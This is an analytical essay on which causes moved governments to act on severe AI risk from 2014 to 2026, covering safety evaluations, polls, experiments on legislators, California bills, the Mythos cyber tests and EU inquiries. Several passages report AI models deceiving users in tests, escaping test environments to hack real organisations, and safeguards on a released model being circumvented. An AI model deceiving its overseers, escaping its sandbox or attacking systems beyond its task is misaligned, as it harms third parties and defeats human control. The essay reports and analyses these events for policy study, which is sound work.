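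The officials did not mention the hired worker, and they cited GPT-4's system card on how companies train models. They relied instead on a later ARC report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which they cited four times. By then ARC no longer helped a model when it got stuck. The officials used the report as evidence of weakness as well as ability. For example, programs built on GPT-4 and Claude could find information online but were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles. According to *ARC Evals new report*, the researchers concluded that casual users were very unlikely to get these models close to surviving and spreading on their own. The officials reported this fairly, stating that no current system had that ability. They were also careful about biology, noting that existing studies had not compared chatbots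 with a web search.

However, counting notes is a crude way to measure influence. One important experiment can matter more than twenty opinion pieces, and the notes leave out anything secret. The UK government said in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023) that it had also drawn on intelligence assessments. Paul Christiano, an author of the ARC report, was also one of the experts who commented on the discussion paper, which may partly explain the report's prominence.

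Officials relied even more on expert opinion in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Government Office for Science prepared the annex between April and September, with advice from more than 50 experts, including Hinton, Hassabis and an adviser from Apollo. It concludes that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, though many experts thought one very unlikely. Officials could reach that conclusion without an alarming experiment because it rests on a lack of evidence. The experiments helped officials describe the risk in the discussion paper, but the government had decided to hold the summit months before it published either document.

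### Evaluation as something to do

These tests probably didn't persuade any government to take an interest in AI risk, but they may have shown officials what to do about it. Neither the extinction statement nor the pause letter had given governments a task they were willing to take on. Governments could hire people to evaluate models, and there was a recent precedent. OpenAI had let ARC examine GPT-4 before releasing it in March, and in May Sunak asked three companies for similar access. It is not clear whether he knew about ARC's work, but the companies certainly did, and it is easier to agree to something one company has already tried.

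If Sunak's request did follow this precedent, the practice of testing influenced him more than any result. ARC's findings were mostly reassuring about current models, but the government still wanted more tests. Its officials wrote in the discussion paper that safety testing was "ad-hoc", with no established standards, and in the annex that there were no agreed ways to measure the most dangerous abilities. Both points supported a testing institute because existing experiments had settled so little.

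Officials could also have got the idea of testing from elsewhere. Governments had long required safety tests for medicines and aircraft, and the European Parliament wanted independent experts to help test foundation models. But officials couldn't have learned from aircraft testing how to check whether a chatbot will deceive its user. Without the small field that ARC and Apollo belonged to, Sunak could still have announced an institute, but its staff would have had far less idea how to start.

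Testing was also politically convenient. It let Sunak act without passing a law, and the companies preferred it to a pause. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". AISI's own summary, *First AI Safety Summit*, records agreement on "the importance of testing" and mentions no binding rule. The existence of safety tests therefore probably shaped the British response, and may also have made it easier for the government to put off regulation. The officials who wrote the discussion paper warned that nobody could test a model in every situation it would meet, and that nobody had a reliable way to predict its behaviour in the rest.

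## Studies of what persuades legislators and the public

Controlled studies can separate the effects of influences that reached officials at almost the same time in 2023. The only large experiment of this kind on legislators and AI took place a year before ChatGPT's release.

### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, in late 2021 (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). The emails offered information about AI and invited legislators to a webinar that December. Each legislator received one of six versions, chosen at random.

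The narrative emails contained a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error. The expert emails contained neutral facts about AI and came with fact sheets. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 1,200 legislators.

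Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links, who clicked to register for the webinar and who attended it. They report in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* that, compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and narratives raised it by 34 per cent. They treat the two as equally effective. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. Legislators engaged more if they worked in well-resourced legislatures or in states with little experience of AI policy.

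These are relative increases. If 10 per cent of the control group had engaged, a 34 per cent increase would raise that to 13.4 per cent, a gain of about one legislator in every 30.

None of the emails tested a candidate cause from 2023. The expert information came from fact sheets, not safety experiments, and the stories were not about extinction. But the stories worked about as well as the facts. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, reports a similar finding from Penn State. The result does not support the assumption, common among people who think experiments earn legitimacy, that policymakers facing a technical subject will pay most attention to technical evidence, but it also gives no reason to leave evidence out. It fits accounts from White House officials, who explained Biden's interest with stories about a cloned voice and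 a fake picture of his dog.

Clicks are only a proxy for policy attention. A click takes a second, and an aide may make it. Attending a webinar takes more time, but it doesn't commit anyone to a hearing or a bill. The control emails also linked to an organisation's website, which is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest, so part of the effect may be curiosity about the link. And attention can come without support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

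### Agreement with the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. It estimated that 59 per cent of adults agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. When YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 voters in July, 70 per cent agreed, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. AIPI, the AI Policy Institute, is a think tank that commissioned the poll for its own launch and said it wanted to use public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". (Its press release was a little careless. The share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe is 83 per cent at the top and 86 per cent further down.)

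One poll surveyed adults and the other voters, and different organisations recruited the respondents in different ways, so the rise from 59 to 70 per cent doesn't show that public opinion shifted over the summer.

Agreement with the sentence about extinction was lower in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government published just before the Bletchley summit. It ranged from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea, though no more than 13 per cent disagreed in any of the nine countries. Independent testing of powerful AI had more support in every country, from 59 per cent in Japan to 76 per cent in Britain and Singapore. Testing, the remedy Sunak had chosen, therefore appealed even to people who had no view on extinction.

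None of these polls can show whether the signatories persuaded anyone. A person may agree with the statement without having heard of Hinton, and might have agreed with it a year earlier. Agreeing is also easy, since it commits the respondent to nothing. According to AI Impacts, a research group that has collected many such polls, most people agree with the statement, which puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but they worry more about those two threats and climate change when a poll lists specific threats. Fewer than 1 per cent call AI the most important political issue. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that some of those who disagreed argued that other threats were more imminent, while another 23.4 per cent of the explanations rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

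Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults on 14 April, before the statement and before Hinton left Google, which provides a baseline for measuring whether people changed their minds. In both this poll and its June poll, it asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. A randomly chosen person from the June poll had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50 per cent would mean no change. In June, 68 per cent still worried "only a little bit" or less.

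The same two polls could be misread as showing a large change, because they measured views on extinction from AI in different ways. In April, respondents chose from a set of phrases, and 66 per cent chose "not at all likely". In June, respondents estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 as a number. The median was 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent, which many people would call "not at all likely".

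The news about Hinton and the extinction statement had little visible effect on public worry by early June. Many Americans may not have heard about the statement within three days, and worry in daily life isn't quite the same as belief in a distant catastrophe. If public fear put pressure on the White House, as Venkatasubramanian thought, the statement probably hadn't added much to that fear yet. The polls can't measure how much ChatGPT had added, because both were taken after its release.

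### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured people's views before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

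About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent.

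Participants who knew less about the arguments beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about them raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Most politicians in early 2023 were new to the subject, so they may have been easier to persuade than machine learning researchers. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and an hour of discussion could have changed people's opinion of how much they had known.

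This audience was unusual. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent, and only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the extinction statement in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and that some may have felt pressure to report more concern afterwards. The study had no control group, and the two researchers were the speaker and the moderator. It also cannot separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of his manner, his standing or the evidence he mentioned. The study is decent evidence that an event like this can shift a willing audience's views by a few points, at least for the evening.

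News coverage may have a similar effect. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch people who read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the risk over the next century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. These surveys also had no control group, and participants answered the same question twice within minutes, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

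One reader suggested that a CNN video worked especially well because it featured the physicist Stephen Hawking. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with a documentary filmmaker who spoke well, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not performed unusually well. Nobody could settle the disagreement from these data, because there were only 50 people per item and the items differed in format, speaker and argument all at once.

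### Who delivers the warning

To test the effect of reputation properly, researchers would have to give people the same warning about AI and vary only its source. No published experiment seems to have done this with a famous scientist, a company chief and an unnamed study. Researchers have compared a scientist with a journalist as the source of a message about AI, but that message was about AI's effect on the environment.

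Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each one of four passages to read. Three were by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy, who wrote an early warning about several technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a dramatic near future. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages changed their views by a statistically significant amount.

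This result doesn't rule out an effect of reputation. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Each author also made a different argument, so even if Russell's passage had clearly been the most persuasive, the cause could have been his reasoning and not his name.

In a set of American focus groups, a real incident was more persuasive than warnings from company chiefs. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which people used dials to react to a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the three men with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test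 environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants then found the future risks much more plausible, and many were horrified, most of whom had not heard of the incident before.

The result suggests that evidence persuades people more than authority does. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, Engagious gives no sample size, and other parts of the script also changed. The warnings came from businessmen, whom conservatives may distrust for reasons that don't apply to Hinton. The escape was an accident, so we can't infer from it how people would react to a deliberately arranged demonstration such as Apollo's insider trader. Participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, which again suggests that support for testing doesn't depend on fear of extinction.

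Other experiments have varied the message rather than the messenger. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares articles that describe AI in human terms with articles that don't, and adds a "Doomsday" set about severe risks. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford dissertation with 1,200 American participants, varied the emotional appeal of a warning. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for raising perceived risk, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on telling people that regulation could work, which the extinction statement did not do. In three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, concern about AI's present harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. This is evidence against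 the worry that talk of extinction distracts the public, though we can't infer from it whether such talk distracts ministers.

### A more decisive experiment

A better test could use the same 7,300 state legislators. Each office would receive the same short warning that advanced AI might escape human control, with an invitation to a private half-hour briefing. The offices would be randomly assigned to five groups, and only one paragraph of the message would differ between groups.

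| Group | What the email adds to the warning |
| --- | --- |
| No source | Nothing |
| Famous scientists | Hinton and Bengio have given this warning |
| Company chiefs | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have given this warning |
| Safety experiment | An unnamed research team found that a model deceived its user in a test |
| Visible capability | A link to an AI product, with a task to try |

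The main outcome would be whether the legislator attended the briefing within two months. Half an hour of a legislator's time is a small but direct measure of policy attention. Researchers who did not know which email each office had received could then count speeches, hearings and bills on AI over the next session and check what the bills would require. If legislators in the safety experiment group proposed testing more often than the others, that would support the content version of the legitimacy claim, even if their attendance rate at the briefing was no higher.

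The number of offices needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups that attend. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose 5 per cent attend without a source and 8 per cent attend when the email names Hinton and Bengio. Detecting that difference takes about 1,060 offices per group, or 5,300 in all, so there are enough legislators.

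Ranking the causes is harder. If the scientists brought in 8 per cent of offices and the safety experiment 10 per cent, a study would need about 3,200 offices per group to detect the difference. Five groups of that size would require more than twice as many state legislators as there are. Researchers could drop the other three groups and compare only the scientists and the safety experiment, which would take about 6,400 offices. They could also adapt a method that the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He randomly gave legislators information about bills and measured how their positions changed. With several AI bills, researchers could give the same legislator a scientist's warning about one and a test result about another, which would cancel out some of the differences between legislators.

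Even this experiment could not recreate early 2023. Almost every legislator has now seen a chatbot, and many have heard the scientists' warnings, so the group whose email cited no source would already know much of what the other emails added. An email from a stranger also has less force than a demonstration by a president's own staff. A null result for the email citing the safety experiment would count against the attention version of the claim among state legislators today, but would be weaker evidence about the officials who saw Casagrande's black box.

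## The same causes in other years

Nobody can rerun 2023, but the same causes appeared in different combinations in other years. In 2015, famous people warned about AI before anything like ChatGPT was available. In 2024 and 2025, Hinton and Bengio backed measures that would have cost AI companies much more than a summit did. In 2026, American officials responded to tests of a model the public could not use.

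### Hawking, Musk and the letter of 2015

Stephen Hawking was probably the most famous living scientist when he told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". That October, Elon Musk had told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and suggested national or international oversight. In January 2015 both men signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, as did Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis.

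The letter called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction, though an attached research agenda discussed losing control of superintelligent machines. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month, so the signatories got some of what they wanted without government action.

In October 2016, the Obama White House published a report called *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It described the fear that machines might improve themselves until people could no longer control them, and concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy". One reason was that officials accepted what they took to be the consensus of industry experts, that AI with a person's general abilities was at least decades away. The other was that they thought the right policies for the time being were almost the same whether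 or not the fears were justified: dealing with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, and funding long-term research. Obama told Wired that month that his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

The White House answered the warnings. The fame of the people who gave them led to a few paragraphs on severe AI risk in a government report, but not to a summit, testing institute or rule.

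Comparing 2016 with 2023 doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because the people warning about AI had changed too. Hawking was a physicist and Musk a businessman, so officials in 2016 could set both aside by citing people who built AI. By 2023, some of the most respected of those people were giving the warning themselves. Bengio had changed his mind largely because of ChatGPT, so it may have influenced officials both directly and through the experts they listened to.

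AI had an impressive public success in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. But officials could not try AlphaGo themselves, and it could only play Go. Musk seems to have understood the problem. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before anything went wrong. He complained that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. No state law on severe AI risk is known to have resulted.

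Safety researchers had one small success in the 2016 White House report, which gave superintelligence little weight. Its passage on safety went through the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out only four months earlier. The paper set out a research agenda without experimental results, so its inclusion supports the value of presenting the subject soberly more than the value of experiments.

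### SB 1047

By 2024 all three candidate causes were present. Hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots, Hinton and Bengio were warning governments regularly, and researchers had published several experiments on deception and misuse. In February the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have turned the warnings into legal duties. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation led to such harm or an imminent threat of it.

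Hinton, Bengio and Musk endorsed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Famous scientists opposed it too, including LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose ImageNet contest had helped make Hinton's reputation. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

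Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and would have applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but insisted that any law be informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones.

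Taken at face value, Newsom's message fits the legitimacy claim. He had heard from the most famous scientists in the field, found that insufficient and asked for evidence. But asking for more evidence is also a convenient way to reject a bill that powerful companies dislike, and Newsom noted in the same message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, including some on deepfakes, and those dealt with harms that voters could already see.

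### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom's later behaviour is a better guide to whether he meant it. When he announced the veto, he asked Li, Carnegie Endowment head Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead an expert group on rules for advanced models. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Li had opposed SB 1047, so critics could not fairly say he had picked a group of alarmists.

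The report drew on experiments much more heavily than the British discussion paper of 2023. It found that the evidence on AI helping novices with weapons, and on loss of control, had grown even since its March draft. It relied partly on companies' reports of sudden jumps in their models' abilities, and it discussed research on models that deceive their trainers. It also argued that governments should not wait for harm, because simulations and comparisons with other industries count as evidence too. It recommended openness about safety practices, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system and more testing by outsiders.

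Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow many of these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Follow a safety plan and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
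| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

One clause shows how much alignment research had influenced the law's wording. It requires companies to report any incident in which a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It exempts tests designed to bring out such behaviour, evidently because the drafters knew that researchers produce this kind of deception on purpose.

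This is the best case so far for the content version of the legitimacy claim, but experiments probably don't explain why the second bill became law and the first did not. SB 53 required much less. Companies already published most of what it required, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom might well have signed the same bill in 2024, before the newer experiments, if it had reached him. Because the evidence grew and the requirements were weakened over the same period, we can't tell from one pair of bills which change mattered more.

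### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The signatories were a broader group than those of the extinction statement, and there was much better evidence about models' behaviour than in 2023.

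No government is known to have adopted the ban or held a summit in response. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws like the one California had just passed. If the signatures of Hinton and Bengio had been enough to set government policy, governments should have acted on the requests made in 2024 or in October 2025. Unlike those two requests, the extinction statement was one a government could agree with and then choose for itself what to do.

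### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The administration that issued the December order considered tests of its own the following spring. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and declined to release it to the public. That day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

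News coverage of the announcement came too late to explain the meeting. Anthropic had told officials beforehand what its own tests showed about the model's abilities. Mythos had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, Anthropic's security team got a browser to let one website read data from another, which could be a victim's bank. Neither the bankers nor the public could try the model. By the definitions used for 2023, this was a safety experiment and not visible capability.

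Reputation doesn't explain the response either. The administration distrusted Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a risk to its supply chain after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were in court. David Sacks, an investor who had just stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, had long accused Anthropic of frightening people to obtain regulation. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* reports that he said on a podcast that in this case the danger was "more on the real side". Because Sacks was an opponent, his remark is strong evidence that the findings themselves mattered. It helps that others can check whether a program has a reported weakness, which they can't do with a prediction about extinction.

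The AI Security Institute, which the British government founded under another name after Sunak's speech in 2023, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder kind simulates an attack on a company's whole network. One simulation has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated networks had no defenders and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

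In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished the same simulation six times out of ten, up from three. With only ten attempts each, that rise could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

A White House briefing on the newest models helped to alarm Vice President JD Vance, according to *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal story reposted by Sarkariforms. On a call in April he told the heads of the leading AI companies that attacks could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The Journal does not say whether the briefing included test results, but Vance was worried about the ability the tests had measured.

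Officials then began drafting an executive order, and Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic aide, suggested treating models like medicines, which need approval before sale. The White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. Under the draft order, the government would invite companies to give security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way.

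*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes this to phone calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Sacks feared that a voluntary scheme would in practice become a licence. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Trump hated regulation and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". If that is accurate, the tests had drawn a great deal of attention to AI risk but had not made the people associated with it respectable to the president.

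Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cut the 90 days to 30 and kept a clause ruling out any compulsory licence. It also told the National Security Agency to use a secret set of tests to decide which models the scheme should cover. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks obtained the shorter period, while others in the administration had wanted a compulsory scheme.

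CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says that the order "has its roots in Anthropic's Mythos", though the order doesn't name Mythos or any test. Bessent's words also suggest this. In April he called the model "a step function change in abilities", the Miami Herald reported. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* names a second cause, the elections due in November. Voters disliked AI, and Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked the president to test models before release. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published in May, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured such tests.

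The elections can explain why the White House wanted to be seen acting, but not why the order dealt with software weaknesses rather than jobs or children, which worried voters more. That choice makes sense only in light of what Mythos could do. The events of 2026 therefore support the attention version of the legitimacy claim much better than those of 2023 do. The tests had less effect on how strict the rules were. During the spring, the proposals grew milder even as the test results grew more worrying, going from Hassett's licence to a voluntary 90 days and then 30. CSIS doubts that the order changed much in practice, because the main developers already had agreements with the Commerce Department to test their models before release.

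### The call about Fable 5

A week after the order, a single test result had a much more drastic effect. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people using it for attacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Bessent, and he did that day. By the following evening the Commerce Department had forbidden Anthropic to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without its approval. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it took both models offline.

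This was the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model, and it came about a day after officials heard of a test. No event in 2023 links an experiment to a government's decision so closely. Jassy mentioned the Amazon test in passing on a call about something else. If the call had been about something less urgent to the White House, or if he had kept to its subject, historians would not know about the test. They may be missing similar cases.

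The test was still only part of the cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in The Washington Post that the National Security Agency had been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of links to China. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about all the leading models, but the controls applied only to Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and that people could get the same results from other companies' models, but this did not persuade the officials. A government guided mainly by the technical evidence would have checked that argument before acting, or at least given the company more than the 90 minutes it got. Within a week the two sides were reportedly negotiating how to restore access and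 judge similar flaws in future.

### Models that got out of their tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In a September assessment, it counted four incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

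These events don't fit neatly among the three candidate causes. The companies had designed the tests to measure the models' skill at hacking, not whether the models would respect the limits of a simulation, so the most alarming finding was an accident. Members of the public also couldn't have seen it by using a product. Unlike Apollo's insider-trading experiment, the accident had real victims, and nobody can object that the researchers arranged it.

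The clearest official response came from the European Union. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that in October the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the largest models, had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed Euronews' account. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which followed a Bloomberg report. Officially, the Commission was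 still assessing the companies' replies.

The incidents almost certainly prompted these inquiries, because the requests were about them. But this was possible only because the EU had a law that applied to such models and had given the AI Office power to enforce it from 2 August, days after the first disclosures. A year earlier, the same accidents might have led to little more than speeches. Even in 2026, the law may not cover them. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers doubted in October that it covered models still being tested. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company found at fault could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

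### Employees and chief executives ask for a slower pace

People inside the companies also gave warnings that summer. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for "deliberately" pacing AI development that AI itself carries out. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, inspectors inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he did not want a general pause.

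These warnings were more impressive than those Sunak heard in May 2023. The same chief executives were involved, but they now wanted limits on their own work, and over a thousand of the people who did that work agreed that governments should prepare for a slower pace. They could also point to the recent incidents as an example. Yet the White House presented its 29 September order on "super intelligence" alongside a voluntary accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sacks dismissed Amodei's November proposals as an attempt to capture the regulators, and none of them had become American law by early December.

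The letter and Amodei may have contributed to the order and the accord, but the incidents, Mythos or the approaching elections may equally have done so. The sequence of events isn't enough to separate their effects. The companies' leaders did not get mandatory rules, which Newsom had also refused to Hinton and Bengio in 2024.

### The years side by side

| Period | Causes present | What people asked for | What governments did |
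| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 to 2016 | Reputation, mostly from outside AI; no product like ChatGPT; very few safety experiments | More research; some oversight | A White House report gave long-term risk little weight |
| 2023 | Reputation; ChatGPT; a few experiments | A pause; a global priority; tests | A summit, testing institutes and a duty to report tests, but no pause |
| 2024 | All three | Enforceable safety duties in California | The legislature passed SB 1047; Newsom vetoed it |
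| 2025, to September | All three, with more experiments | Openness about safety | Newsom signed SB 53 |
| October 2025 | All three | A ban on superintelligence | No ban |
| April to June 2026 | Tests of a model withheld from the public; chatbots in general use | Tests before release | A voluntary American scheme; sudden export controls on one company |
| July to December 2026 | Accidents during tests; warnings from insiders | A slower pace and compulsory checks | EU requests for information; an American order and voluntary accord |

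The rows differ in more than the three causes. The most obvious other difference is which party held power, but party explains less than it seems to. Newsom and Obama were Democrats, and both declined to act on severe risk. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described Trump's advisers as about to adopt many of Biden's policies. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025 but signed an order on testing in 2026. His party was the same both times, so something else must have moved him, though his dislike of regulation probably explains why the testing scheme was voluntary.

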